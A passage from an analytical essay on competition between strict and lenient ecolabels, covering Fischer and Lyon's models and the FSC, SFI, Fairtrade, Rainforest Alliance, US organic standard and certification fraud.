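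The industry body loosens its standard because its lowest-cost members, who wanted a demanding one, leave for the strict label. Their departure raises the average cost among members from 0.316 to 0.395, and the old standard of 2.16 is no longer profitable for the firms that remain.

The group loses almost half its firms, yet total improvement doesn't change. Adding up the improvement under both labels shows why:

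*S* × (*a* − 0.1) + *L* × (*b* − *a*)

= (*S* − *L*) × *a* + *L* × *b* − 0.1*S*

= *p*(*S*) − *p*(*L*) + *p*(*L*) − 0.1*S*

= *p*(*S*) − 0.1*S*

The lenient standard cancels out of the group's calculation, so the group keeps its standard at 9. About 7.2% of firms drop from 9 to 1.53, while 35.1% of firms, which had done nothing, now improve by 1.53. Averaged over all firms, the loss and the gain are both 0.54.

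In this example, the lenient label neither helps nor harms the environment, though it doubles the industry's profit. How one judges a label depends on which label came first. Adding a strict label to a lenient one raises total improvement from 0.94 to 1.40, but the effect of adding a lenient label to a strict one is an open question.

### When firms' costs cluster

Each firm that steps down in the example takes away 7.47 units of improvement, and each newcomer adds 1.53. It takes about 4.9 newcomers to make up for one firm that steps down, and evenly spread costs happen to supply exactly that many. If more firms than that sit in the narrow band of costs where firms step down, the total falls. If more sit in the wide band above it, the total rises. (The sponsors would also change their standards if costs were different, so this is only a rough guide.)

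Fischer and Lyon ran simulations in which costs clustered in various ways. The results below are for the same price function as before, with most firms in a fairly narrow range of costs.

- Where most firms had low costs and a few had high ones, competition reduced total improvement. The group's label on its own could already bring in most firms, so the lenient label found few newcomers and mainly gave firms a cheaper alternative. (The paper calls these costs "skewed toward high costs", because the long tail is at that end.)
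- Where costs clustered in the middle, competition also reduced the total, because both labels were after the same firms.
- Where most firms had high costs and a few had low ones, competition increased the total. On its own, the group had to choose between a strict label for the few and an easier one for the many. With a lenient label to look after the many, it could ask more of the few.

The outcome also depends on how much buyers will pay for a small improvement. The next table keeps costs clustered in the middle and varies the price function. Under the "bowed" function, buyers pay a lot for the first improvements and little for later ones, while under the "flat" function they pay less for the first improvements.

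| Price function | Price at a standard of 1 | Price at a standard of 9 | Group's share of firms alone | Group's share with a rival | Group's response | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.69 | 2.30 | 53% | About 18% | Tightens | Falls |
| Bowed | 1.20 | 2.26 | 80% | 20% | Loosens | Falls |
| Flat | 0.45 | 2.36 | 16% | 5% | Tightens | Rises |

With bowed prices, the group alone already certifies four fifths of the industry. A lenient label can add only the remaining fifth, and it draws away most of the firms already certified because products that meet an easy standard sell for nearly as much as those that meet a moderately strict one. With flat prices, neither label attracts many firms. Both draw on firms with low costs, and in that part of the range firms become more numerous as costs rise. The lenient label therefore brings in many newly certified firms for each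 one that switches from the strict label.

The industry body loosened its standard in every simulation, while the group sometimes tightened its own and sometimes loosened it. The firms that find the group's standard most expensive to meet leave for the lenient label. If few of the remaining firms are near the new cutoff, the group tightens, because a stricter standard would drive hardly any of them away. If many are, it loosens to keep them. Total improvement always fell when the group loosened its standard, but sometimes rose and sometimes fell when it tightened.

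Fischer and Lyon suggest that the effect of competition between labels could change as an industry matures. At first only a few specialists can improve cheaply, and a lenient label may help by drawing in the other firms. Later, once most firms have learned to improve cheaply, the lenient label mainly gives them a way to do less, and merging the labels might be better. This is plausible, but it comes from comparing simulations, not from following any industry over time. Fischer and Lyon also chose the simulations to show a range of effects, so the share in which competition did harm would not show how often it does harm in practice.

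### When prices respond to the rival label

The model assumes that the price of a product with a strict label depends only on its own standard. In real shops, the price probably also depends on how many such products there are and how good the cheaper alternative is. *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2016) lets buyers differ in what they would pay and lets prices adjust. To keep this manageable, it allows only two kinds of firm, low-cost and high-cost.

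The main conclusion also holds in the later model. When each sponsor offers a single standard, competition reduces total improvement if the two kinds of firm have similar costs. It can produce more improvement than the group's label alone only if the cost gap is wide, and the most natural case again has more high-cost firms than low-cost ones. In the first model, however, the industry always earned more with both labels than with its own alone, while in the later one the group's label never raises the industry's profit and can reduce it.

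The later model also allows an odd reversal in which the industry offers the strict label and the group offers the lenient one. The earlier paper also found this possible, but Fischer and Lyon knew of no real example.

### Labels with several grades

A label can also have grades, such as silver and gold. When the group is the only sponsor, it sometimes gains from grades, which let it offer silver to high-cost firms without giving up gold. But Fischer and Lyon found that when both sponsors can offer grades, total improvement is always lower than with the group's label alone.

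An invented example in their model shows the mechanism. There are 1,000 buyers, whose maximum prices for a product of standard *s* are spread evenly from zero to *s*. Each firm makes one unit. Meeting the standard costs 0.09*s*² for each of 100 low-cost firms and 0.15*s*² for each of 300 high-cost firms.

| Sponsor | Gold standard | Silver standard | Total improvement | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
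| Group alone | 6 | 4 | 1,800 | 96 |
| Industry alone | 5 | 1.67 | 1,000 | 350 |
| Both | 5 | 2 | 1,100 | 345 |

The group alone raises the silver standard to 4, where high-cost firms just break even. Without a silver label, it could set the gold standard as high as 10, but with silver at 4, low-cost firms would choose silver if gold were set above 6.

Once the industry body also offers grades, the group can't hold firms to stricter standards than they prefer. Low-cost firms earn the most at 5 and high-cost firms at 2, so they choose those grades. The group's only effect is to raise silver from 1.67 to 2. The industry body would prefer 1.67, because firms can charge more for gold when silver is worse.

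The sponsors could do slightly better by negotiating. If they agreed on 5.3 for gold and 1.9 for silver, total improvement would stay at 1,100 and profit would rise from 345 to about 347. Fischer and Lyon show that such bargains always exist in their model and suggest that rival labels may merge or cooperate. The published version, *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2019), adds that the result for graded labels holds even if new producers can enter the market.

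I would expect real groups to keep more influence than this, though.

Fischer and Lyon concede that the result seems to conflict with casual evidence that environmental groups set tougher standards than industry likes. Many labels also have only one grade, perhaps because grades are expensive to run or because shoppers can't keep track of them.

Much of this happens because firms' costs differ. Li and van 't Veld (2015), in *Green, greener, greenest*, also studied grades and competition, but assumed that all firms have the same costs. In their model, the industry has no preference about whether labels have grades or compete with other labels, and an environmental group adds a grade only if buyers' tastes are skewed in a particular way.

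Grades can also mislead buyers who know the rules. Ansink and Klapwijk (2026), in *Tier count in traffic-light eco-labels*, give the example of two products that score 0.18 and 0.22 for greenness. If a new cutoff at 0.20 puts them in different grades, a buyer may pay more for the greener one than the small difference is worth to her. In their choice experiment with rubbish bags, adding a middle grade made people more likely to choose the top one. The experiment did not test whether people ended up worse off.

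### Campaigns and other kinds of sponsor

The model leaves out the campaigns that environmental groups often run against lenient labels. Suppose a campaign persuades buyers to pay less for the lenient label. Some firms return to the strict label, while others give up certification. If costs are evenly spread, the two effects on total improvement cancel, because the lenient label's price, *p*(*L*), drops out of the sum just as its standard does. But if the campaign made buyers suspicious of both labels, and they paid 5% less for the strict one, total improvement would fall from 1.40 to about 1.29.

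In Poret's model, two non-profit groups run competing labels. Each cares about both the strictness of its own label and how much sells under it, but one cares mostly about strictness and the other mostly about sales. Competition makes the strict label looser and the lenient one stricter, and it raises the total, measured as strictness times sales. Part of that increase probably comes from ordinary price competition. The model has only two firms, and when there is a single label, only one of them adopts it, to avoid a price war. A second label ends that firm's monopoly on labelled goods.

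*Competing eco-labels and product market competition* (Li, 2016) also has two firms but keeps the industry body as a sponsor. In this model, the industry may choose a standard as strict as the one the group would set alone, leaving total improvement unchanged, because the firms don't have to compete for the same customers if one's product is much greener. An industry label is therefore more likely to be lenient where it serves many small producers, as in farming, than where two large firms want to avoid competing directly.

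*Social Labeling by Competing NGOs* (Heyes and Martin, 2017) finds that competition among a fixed number of non-profit labels raises standards, but that new entrants push them down. Heyes and Martin also show, in *Inefficient NGO labels*, that an established group may limit its label to fewer issues to keep rivals out, even though this leaves society worse off.

### The defence of lenient labels

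Defenders of lenient labels usually argue that they bring in firms that would otherwise do nothing. Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels*, a reply to Lyon, gives an example. A strict label cuts harm by 80 units per firm but attracts only 5 firms, for a total of 400 units. A lenient label cuts harm by 40 units per firm but attracts 20 firms, for a total of 800.

The arithmetic is right, but it treats each label as if it were the only one on the market. A group that wanted the largest total would have set the easier standard itself, so the example is an argument against setting a standard too high. With both labels on the market, the total depends on which firms switch. If the 5 strict firms stay and 15 others take the easier label, the total is 1,000. If 12 firms had held the strict label and all of them had moved to the easier one, the total would have fallen from 960 to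 800.

The article also argues that large buyers need a wide choice of certified products. The American government can require its agencies to buy computers and appliances with certain labels only because so many products carry them. Fischer and Lyon's model leaves out this advantage, since what buyers pay in it doesn't depend on how many firms join.

Another argument for an easy standard is that it gets firms started and can rise later, which works if their costs fall in the meantime. Otherwise, the firms that only just qualified will leave the label when the standard rises. In the main example, raising the lenient standard from 1.53 back to 2.16 would lose the label about 7% of all firms in the industry, and an industry body that answers to those firms may never raise it.

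The sharpest disagreement is over the greenest firms. According to the article, they would stay green even if they left the label, so their leaving would do no environmental harm. Fischer and Lyon assume that no firm improves unless a label lets it charge more. If the article is right, the strict label caused little of the benefit credited to it, and a lenient label can do little harm by drawing firms away. But the 20 firms with the easier label may not have improved because of it either, since many real labels require a level of performance rather than an improvement, and some firms may already meet it.

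## Rival labels for timber, coffee and organic food

Fischer and Lyon's main example is timber, where environmental groups and the industry each sponsor a label. Coffee has more labels, and they don't all promise the same thing. American organic food has a single legal standard, and producers who want easier rules try to change it from within.

### The FSC and the industry's answer

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a treaty to protect forests. Environmental groups, retailers and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) the next year, hoping that wood buyers would enforce rules that governments wouldn't. According to Lawson and Cashore's *Company Choices on Sustainable Forestry Forest Certification*, FSC members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between developed and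 developing countries. Timber companies can vote on the rules, but they can't pass one without support from another chamber.

The American Forest and Paper Association, a trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) a year later to give its members more flexibility. In Europe, associations of forest owners founded the PEFC in 1999, partly because they thought the FSC's rules were poorly suited to small family forests. The PEFC, now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, endorses national schemes that meet its general requirements instead of setting a single rulebook for foresters. It has endorsed the SFI since 2005.

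That same year, a group of environmental organisations bought a full page in The New York Times to call the SFI a "historic greenwashing effort" and compare it to a fox guarding a henhouse. The SFI has since separated from the trade association, and its board now has environmental, social and economic chambers, like that of the FSC's American branch (SFI, 2023). The international stakeholder members listed by PEFC (2025) are still mostly timber and paper companies and their associations, though the list includes a trade union federation.

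### What the two American standards require

The SFI's standard dates from 2022. The FSC published a new American standard in January 2026 after seven years of work, and companies may use the old one until 30 September 2027 (FSC US, 2026). The table summarises the main rules in FSC (2026) and SFI (2022).

| Subject | FSC | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-cuts | Maximum size in three regions only | Average of at most 120 acres, with some exceptions |
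| Old forest | No logging or road building in stands that nobody has ever logged, with narrow exceptions | Companies must support and take part in regional conservation programmes |
| Indigenous rights | Work that may affect legal or customary rights must wait for consent | Companies need a written policy and must confer with Indigenous peoples about public land |
| Stream banks | Minimum buffer widths in several regions, such as 150 feet along Pacific coast fish streams | Companies must follow state or provincial best practice and have their own protection programme |
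| Replacing natural forest with plantations | Banned, except on a very small area and with clear benefits | Allowed after an assessment, unless it harms rare or important forest |

The FSC is less strict on clear-cuts than its reputation suggests, since it sets no fixed size limit in most of the United States. Where it does set one, the limit can be much tighter than the SFI's. On the Pacific coast, the FSC's previous standard held clear-cuts to an average of 40 acres and a maximum of 60. The SFI limits only the average, to 120 acres, so a company that made three clear-cuts of 60 acres each could make a fourth clear-cut of 300 acres.

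SFI and the Sierra Club disagree about whether the SFI standard requires companies to protect old-growth forest. SFI's own comparison says it does, and the standard includes that requirement. But the only test it gives auditors for old growth is whether the company supports and takes part in conservation programmes. Sierra Club's *The FSC US Certification Standards* (2022) concludes that the SFI, unlike the FSC, doesn't require protection. A company that joined a programme and then logged an old stand would violate the intent of the SFI rule, but an auditor might struggle to fail the company.

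The gap between the FSC and the SFI on Indigenous consent has widened. In 2022 the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, said that the FSC's American standard covered only some elements of "free, prior and informed consent", the international norm. The FSC's new standard makes companies wait for consent. If the people who hold the right don't want to take part in the process, the company may go ahead but must still respect the right. On private land, the SFI only encourages companies to contact Indigenous peoples, although companies must respond to any who raise concerns. The SFI replies that more than 40 First Nations and tribes have certified over 10 million acres of their own land under its standard, more than under any other. That shows the label is useful to them as forest owners, but it is weaker evidence that the standard protects them from other companies.

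The product labels also differ in what they require. According to the Sierra Club, wood with the FSC's common "Mix" label must be at least 70% certified or recycled, or come from a batch in which the share labelled matches the share that is certified or recycled. The SFI's "Certified Sourcing" label requires no wood from certified forests, which few shoppers are likely to guess from the word "certified".

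### Whether the standards drew together

Lawson and Cashore found that the two schemes moved closer together in their early years. The FSC made some of its principles easier for industry to accept, and the SFI turned many loose guidelines into systematic rules and gave outsiders some say in them.

*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compared the FSC's and SFI's American standards on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. Both covered much the same issues throughout and added mandatory requirements, but the FSC added more. Its new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may have benefited them. For example, the SFI requires companies to support forestry research and train loggers, which the industry has reasons to want anyway.

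This helps explain why well-informed people disagree about the two labels. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, calls them "very similar in many regards", and they do cover similar subjects and organise their audits in similar ways. But their requirements for foresters look much less alike. Judge-Lord and colleagues compared only the written rules, so their results don't show which scheme enforces its rules better.

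In Fischer and Lyon's model, the industry loosens its standard when a strict rival appears, but the SFI tightened its standard. This doesn't refute the model, because nobody knows what standard, if any, the industry would have set without the FSC.

### Has the FSC loosened?

Some environmentalists think the FSC has become too lenient as well. Greenpeace, which helped design it, let its membership lapse in 2018, saying the FSC didn't protect forests consistently, especially in countries with weak government.

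The FSC used to refuse to certify most plantations that had replaced natural forest after November 1994, but it later relaxed this rule, which gave critics more to object to. A company that cleared forest between November 1994 and the end of 2020 can now qualify if it compensates people it harmed and repairs a proportionate amount of environmental damage. A later owner who took no part in the clearing has to do less. The change lets in companies that the old rule was meant to keep out, but it also gives them a reason to repair damage they might otherwise leave. At a forum in Jakarta in June 2025, communities affected by deforestation and others urged the FSC to speed up such repairs, according to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

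The other change concerns intact forest landscapes, which are large areas with no roads or settlements. In October 2025 the FSC's members voted to allow logging there under certain conditions. Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* says that the FSC had allowed no logging there before. The Sierra Club, citing an FSC directive, says the earlier rule protected at least 80% of each landscape inside certified forests. If the Sierra Club is right, the change is smaller, and how much smaller depends on guidelines that the FSC still has to write for each landscape.

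Zwerts, who led the camera-trap study of mammals in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, proposed the motion. He argued that governments had already set these areas aside for logging, so if certified companies stayed out, uncertified companies or illegal loggers would move in. He also said that without the motion the FSC would soon have lost all relevance in the Amazon, which is an argument about the label's market share rather than the forest. If he is wrong that other loggers would replace the certified companies, the FSC will keep its members in the Amazon but harm the forest.

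### Who has the forests, and who has the customers

Around 2012, the FSC covered 143 million hectares and the PEFC 232 million. By the end of 2025, the FSC had grown by 20% to 171.4 million hectares and the PEFC by 28% to 296.0 million, so their relative sizes hardly changed. The SFI accounted for almost half of the PEFC's area, mostly in Canada. Both schemes lost a large area in 2022, when they shut out Russian timber after the invasion of Ukraine.

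Some forests carry both labels, so adding the two areas overstates the total. PEFC (2018) counted these forests once and put the total at 431.4 million hectares in mid-2017.

The balance varies a lot by country. In Germany, the PEFC covered 79.3% of woodland in 2024 and the FSC 10.9%, according to *PEFC*, a page from Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency. The FSC's share had just fallen by almost 4 percentage points, which the agency says was mainly because the state of Hesse withdrew over 340,000 hectares of its own forest.

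The FSC is far ahead in chain-of-custody certificates, which sawmills, printers and traders need to sell labelled wood. At the end of 2025 they held 68,037 from the FSC and 13,977 from the PEFC. These figures don't measure the amount of wood, since a large mill counts the same as a small printer. But they suggest that forest owners tend to prefer the PEFC's schemes, while companies closer to the final customer more often want the FSC's logo.

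An owner's choice of label can depend on who writes the standard, as well as on cost. Lawson and Cashore describe JD Irving, a Canadian timber company that was an early supporter of the FSC in both eastern Canada and the north-eastern United States. It later withdrew its support in Canada but kept it in the United States, where the forests were much the same. In Canada, some of the company's oldest opponents had joined the group writing the regional standard, and Irving felt shut out. In the American region, environmental groups and landowners were more used to working together, and they produced a standard the company could accept.

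### Fairtrade's rivals in coffee

The first Fairtrade label, Max Havelaar, appeared on coffee in the Netherlands in 1988, and the national labels united in 1997 as Fairtrade International, which certified only organisations of small farmers for coffee. It certified plantations for some other crops, such as tea and bananas, because plantations grew much of the supply.

Fairtrade's rivals differed from it in emphasis as well as strictness. The Rainforest Alliance, a conservation group based in New York, began by certifying banana farms in the early 1990s, and its standard dealt more with trees and wildlife than with prices. Guatemalan growers and the coffee business of the Dutch retailer Ahold started UTZ later that decade, and it emphasized good farm management and traceability. A buyer who cared about birds could reasonably prefer the Rainforest Alliance, but both labels were more lenient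 than Fairtrade on farmers' earnings because neither guaranteed a minimum price.

| Scheme | Coffee growers it admits | Guaranteed minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Fairtrade International | Organisations of small farmers | Yes |
| Fair Trade USA | Also large estates and small farmers outside cooperatives | Yes |
| Rainforest Alliance (merged with UTZ in 2018) | Farms of any size | No |
| Starbucks's C.A.F.E. Practices | Farms of any size | No |

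Fair Trade USA, the American member of Fairtrade International, left at the end of 2011 so that it could certify coffee estates. It argued that hired workers on estates are often poorer than farmers who own land, and that a label meant to help the poor shouldn't exclude them. The Costa Rican evidence gives this some support, since farm owners there gained from Fairtrade but pickers did not.

Many cooperatives and the roasters who bought from them opposed the move. They feared that an estate could fill a supermarket's whole order more cheaply than dozens of small farms. Their more immediate worry was that estates would compete for limited demand, since cooperatives already couldn't find Fairtrade buyers for much of their coffee.

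After the split, Fairtrade International set up a new American branch, which now competes with the former member. American shoppers therefore see two fair-trade logos and are unlikely to know why.

### When the company writes the standard

Starbucks launched C.A.F.E. Practices in 2004 with the environmental group Conservation International. Outside firms score farms on a long list of practices, and higher-scoring farms get better status as suppliers. Some rules are absolute, such as the ban on child labour. Suppliers must also show how much of the price reached the farmer, but Starbucks doesn't promise a minimum.

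Starbucks says it buys about 3% of the world's coffee, nearly all of it through this scheme. That is roughly twice what all traders together bought on Fairtrade terms in 2024. In January 2024 the National Consumers League, an American consumer group, sued Starbucks over its claim of "100% ethical" sourcing, pointing to reports of abuses on farms that supplied it. Independent schemes have had such cases too, so abuses on some farms don't prove that this one is worse. But if Starbucks finds a serious violation, it has to act on it itself, and its own reputation suffers when the news gets out.

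In 2017 Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain and then the world's largest retailer of Fairtrade goods, announced that it would replace the Fairtrade mark on its own-brand tea with "Fairly Traded". Growers would still receive a minimum price and a premium. The main change was that they would have to apply to a body set up by Sainsbury's for the premium money, instead of deciding themselves how to spend it. African tea producers publicly objected that this took away their power. Shoppers would have had trouble telling from the packet that anything had changed.

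Companies can also switch to another independent label. In 2020 Nestlé moved KitKat in Britain and Ireland from Fairtrade to the Rainforest Alliance because it wanted to use one certifier for its cocoa. Britain's Fairtrade Foundation said that cocoa farmers in Ivory Coast would lose almost £1.6 million a year in premiums.

Fairtrade didn't cut its price in response to these departures, but it kept the minimum for washed arabica at $1.40 a pound from 2011 until 2023, so the guarantee fell well behind American inflation. The present minimum of $2.00 buys about what $1.40 did in 2011.

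The Rainforest Alliance has moved a little closer to Fairtrade's approach. After merging with UTZ, it wrote a new standard, in force since 2021, that requires buyers to pay farmers a cash sum on top of the market price. For coffee, buyer and seller negotiate the amount, so it may be small. In 2025 the Rainforest Alliance added a separate standard for regenerative farming, which aims to restore soil and wildlife. This standard applied first to coffee.

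### How "organic" became one legal standard in America

The first organic labels were private. Groups such as California Certified Organic Farmers, founded in 1973, wrote their own standards and inspected their own members. By 1990 more than twenty states had passed organic laws, but the rules differed, so a food could count as organic in one state but not in a neighbouring one.

Congress replaced this patchwork with the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990. The act required the Department of Agriculture to write a national standard with advice from a 15-member board representing farmers, food companies, environmentalists, consumer advocates and others. The department published its draft in December 1997. Against the board's advice, it did not rule out genetically engineered crops, irradiated food or sewage sludge as fertiliser, and asked for public comment on them.

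The department received more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile. In May 1998 the Secretary of Agriculture announced that the rule would exclude all three practices. The department published a second draft in 2000 and, that December, a final rule banning the practices. The rule took full effect in October 2002.

The law also lets private certifiers put their own logos on organic food, but they may not require farmers to go beyond the federal rules to use those logos. Certifiers therefore can't attract farmers with a lower standard or shoppers with a higher one under their own name. In Germany, by contrast, farmers' associations still run stricter labels on top of the European Union's organic standard. Bioland, one of the largest, requires the whole farm to be organic, while EU law lets a farmer keep organic and conventional fields side by side.

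At least 84 countries had national standards when the columnist Entine surveyed ecolabels, and he noted that these also differed, sometimes radically.

A timber company that dislikes the FSC can join the SFI, but an American farmer can't call food organic without meeting the federal standard. Anyone who wants a looser organic standard therefore has to change the law or how officials interpret it. In February 2003 Congress added a clause to a spending bill that would have let producers of organic meat use ordinary feed when organic feed was too expensive. Congress repealed the clause two months later, after farmers and food companies protested. In 2005 a court ruled that the 1990 law prohibited synthetic ingredients in processed organic food, and Congress amended the law to allow them.

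Tightening the standard can take much longer. The department issued stricter rules on animal welfare in January 2017, withdrew them in 2018 under a new administration and issued a revised version in 2023. Existing egg farms have until 2029 to meet some of the rules on outdoor space.

### Organic tomatoes without soil

Hydroponic growers feed plants through water, often in greenhouses and without soil. Many organic farmers see building up the soil as the purpose of organic farming. They believe the 1990 law rules out hydroponics because it requires an organic crop plan to foster soil fertility. Hydroponic growers reply that they use permitted nutrients, avoid forbidden pesticides and save water and land.

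The advisory board recommended a ban on organic certification for hydroponic crops in 2010, but the department did not adopt it. By November 2017, when the board rejected a ban by 8 votes to 7, hydroponic companies were selling large amounts of organic tomatoes and berries. A group of farms and the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, sued. They lost in 2021 and again on appeal in 2022, when the judges accepted the department's view that the soil requirement applies only to farms that use soil.

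The European Union requires organic crops to grow in soil, with a temporary exception for some Nordic greenhouses. A tomato grown without soil can therefore qualify as organic under the American rules but not the European ones.

Some of the farmers who lost the argument started their own label, the Real Organic Project, in 2018. It requires soil for crops and pasture for livestock, and more than a thousand farms have joined. Around the same time, the Rodale Institute, the clothing company Patagonia and the soap maker Dr. Bronner's started Regenerative Organic Certified, which adds rules on soil, animals and workers and has bronze, silver and gold levels. Both schemes admit only farms already certified organic.

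These labels let farmers compete on strictness again, but shoppers must learn both what the new logo means and that the familiar organic seal doesn't guarantee what they may have assumed. Farmers who still depend on that seal have reason to be careful about how much they publicize its limits.

### Exceptions instead of a race to the bottom

The hardest disputes in all three markets were over which producers to certify. The FSC opened its label to companies that had cleared forests, on condition that they repair the damage. Fairtrade International refused to admit coffee estates and lost its American member. The Department of Agriculture accepted hydroponic growers for organic certification, and farmers who grow in soil created an additional label. In each case, the producers seeking certification could supply large volumes, which made them hard to turn away.

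The FSC and the SFI both added requirements, the Rainforest Alliance began to require a cash payment to farmers, and the final organic rule was stricter than the first draft. This was not a simple race to the bottom, in which rivals keep cutting their requirements to win producers and the strict label either follows or disappears. But producers and buyers could still move to easier schemes, as Hesse and Nestlé did, even if no scheme lowered its standard.

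Strict labels loosened mostly by making exceptions for particular producers, and these are harder to notice than a general cut in standards. When the 1997 organic draft named three practices that people could picture and dislike, hundreds of thousands wrote in. Hydroponic tomatoes carry the same seal as tomatoes grown in soil, but most people who buy them have probably never heard of the vote.

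## What kept some certifications credible

A label is credible if the producers who carry it do what it claims, and popular if many shoppers know and trust it. A popular label may not be credible, because shoppers can't see what the producers do. For example, shoppers might trust a label because they think 95% of the packets carrying it are genuine, when only 75% are.

The FSC's label may be less reliable than its reputation suggests. The FSC calls its logo "the world's most trusted mark for sustainable forestry", according to Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025). But Phil Guillery, who led its work against fraud from 2011 to 2021, estimated that 20–30% of FSC claims were false, according to Holst's *Former FSC Integrity Director*. The FSC (2025) replied that his claims were outdated and the estimate unverified, while a serving official told Mongabay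 anonymously that the real figure was probably higher. These are insiders' guesses, and nobody seems to have measured the share.

Recognition is an even weaker sign of credibility than trust. LSE Business Review's *Which eco-labels deliver what they promise?* (2018) describes the EU's Flower as Europe's most widely recognised eco-label, but 40% of people in the United Kingdom said they didn't know what it meant.

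A label can be credible without being strict. A scheme owner that tightens its rules without inspecting more carefully may even make its label less credible, because more producers will fall short of the rules.

### What the sponsor tells a buyer

The study of label sponsors by Darnall and colleagues covers rules rather than conduct. They started from a directory of 436 labels and kept the 352 that were still running, reachable and based in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. They had complete answers for only 189, partly because most of the managers they surveyed didn't reply. The managers answered ten yes-or-no questions about their own labels. The researchers compared how many labels of each type had each rule, without combining the answers into a score.

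| Rule | Independent (117 labels) | Government (31) | Industry (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must supply performance data | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| Sponsor assesses the label's impacts | 70% | 71% | 46% |
| Firms must improve over time | 62% | 61% | 44% |
| Outside audits | 64% | 68% | 49% |
| Outside certification | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| Reports on correcting failures | 80% | 65% | 68% |
| Public audit or assessment reports | 38% | 36% | 24% |

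Independent labels were ahead of industry labels on six of the seven rules, and four of those gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Industry labels were ahead only on performance data, which a firm can supply without improving anything.

The study by Darnall and colleagues supports distrust of industry labels better than it supports a ranking of government and independent labels. It places government labels between the other two and closer to industry's, but on four of the seven rules they are closer to the independent labels. Only two of the seven differences between government and independent labels were even weakly significant, at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce two or more such differences about 15% of the time if the comparisons were statistically independent.

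The gap between independent and industry labels may be larger than the study found. Industry labels made up 30% of all labels but only 22% of those studied, perhaps because managers of the weakest ones chose not to answer. However, the question about correcting failures also counted labels that only recommend such reports.

The study can't show what happens in practice, because a label with a rule on outside audits gets a yes even if the auditors invent their readings, as many did in Gujarat.

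van der Ven (2015), in *Correlates of rigorous and credible transnational governance*, scored 123 international labelling bodies on 38 recommended practices, such as guarding against conflicts of interest. Non-profit bodies and those with environmental groups as partners followed more of them. But he found no evidence that bodies funded by industry followed fewer. It may matter more who helps to write the rules than who pays for the work, although his scores, too, measure procedures and not results.

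### A word reserved by law

Losing a certificate hurts a producer more if the law reserves the word on the label for certified products. An American farmer who loses organic certification can't keep selling the crop as organic under an easier label. The National Organic Program suspended or revoked the certificates of nearly 1,000 businesses in the five years to 2017, according to Sustainable Food News' *Organic farms from top 2 organic states lose certification*.

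The government can also act against certifiers, though slowly. American auditors found numerous deficiencies at the Turkish office of the certifier Control Union in July 2017, and no improvement in October 2018. The Department of Agriculture then suspended the office, which affected 200 businesses (Frühschütz, *USA suspends Control Union of Turkish Office*). Farms and certifiers that ask for a hearing stay certified until their appeals end, according to USDA's *AMS Decisions*. This protects the innocent but also lets cheats keep selling during the appeal.

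Nor did the law stop Randy Constant from selling false organic grain for years.

### Three chambers, three vetoes

An FSC motion needs a majority in each of the three chambers, so timber companies can't loosen the standard on their own, but they can stop everyone else from tightening it.

The FSC's 2022 assembly in Bali shows both effects. Earthsight, a group that campaigns against illegal logging, reported the votes in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. One motion, which came after 34 groups signed a critical open letter, would have let the FSC expel members for denigrating it. The motion won 73% support in the economic chamber, but the other two chambers rejected it.

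Another motion would have required companies to join a system for tracing certified wood. It got 74% of the total vote and 90% of the environmental chamber, but failed because the economic chamber voted 54 to 46 against it. It would have passed if just over 4% of that chamber, or about 1.4% of all votes, had switched sides. The economic chamber also blocked a rule requiring firms that advertise an FSC chain-of-custody certificate to handle at least some FSC wood.

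The voting system stops any single interest from loosening the rules on its own, but it doesn't stop a change that all the chambers support. The same assembly voted to let in companies that had cleared forest between 1994 and 2020, with 90% of the environmental chamber in favour. Many of these members may have thought that the promised repairs would do more good than keeping the companies out.

A new version of the tracing motion passed in October 2025. The FSC will gradually require companies to record certified volumes in a shared digital system, with full use by 2030, according to FSC (2025).

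### Buyers and campaigners who know the difference

The British retailer Kingfisher proposed that motion, and the WWF seconded it. A retailer has more reason than a shopper to care about false claims. It buys enough wood to make checking worthwhile, and a journalist who finds illegal timber in its shops will name it in the headline.

van der Ven (2019), in *Beyond Greenwash*, argues that this is the main thing that makes labels credible. A label aimed at large retailers has to protect them from critics, and the fees from large firms pay for better oversight. In his account, the type of business that uses a label matters and the type of body that runs it does not. That sits awkwardly with his earlier finding about non-profits and environmental partners. Perhaps large retailers simply prefer labels with environmental groups behind them, in which case it is hard to separate the two explanations.

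Large buyers don't always press for strictness. Earthsight linked Ikea, a founding member of the FSC, to illegally logged but FSC-certified wood from Ukraine and Russia, and complained that the company did not use its influence to get the rules changed. Nestlé and Sainsbury's moved products away from Fairtrade. A retailer that has promised to sell only certified wood by a certain date needs a lot of it, and a stricter label would make it scarcer.

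Campaigners have detected much of the fraud. Outsiders apparently prompted nine of ten cases that the FSC has confirmed as fraud on its website since 2017, according to an Earthsight count reported by Mongabay. The FSC says it also uses sources other than outside tips.

Environmental groups can also put pressure on the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) by threatening to leave. Earthsight's head told Mongabay that the FSC depends heavily on the credibility of the WWF's panda logo, and that a genuine threat by the WWF to resign would change the FSC more than anything else. But a group can carry out that threat only once, and when Greenpeace let its membership lapse in 2018, the FSC's environmental chamber lost a strict member.

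### Suspending certifiers

Shoppers are unlikely to punish a certifier that goes easy on its clients, but the certifier needs accreditation to sell FSC certificates. The FSC uses a single accreditation body, Assurance Services International (ASI), so certifiers can't choose a lenient one.

ASI does use its powers. In December 2024 it suspended a certifier after finding evidence of "ghost audits", according to FSC (2026). In a ghost audit, the certifier reports an inspection that never took place and invents the records. The FSC didn't name the certifier, but it may have been RINA, an Italian one. RINA's page *FSC®* says that ASI suspended RINA's chain-of-custody accreditation worldwide for six months from 19 December 2024 because outside auditors in China had broken FSC requirements.

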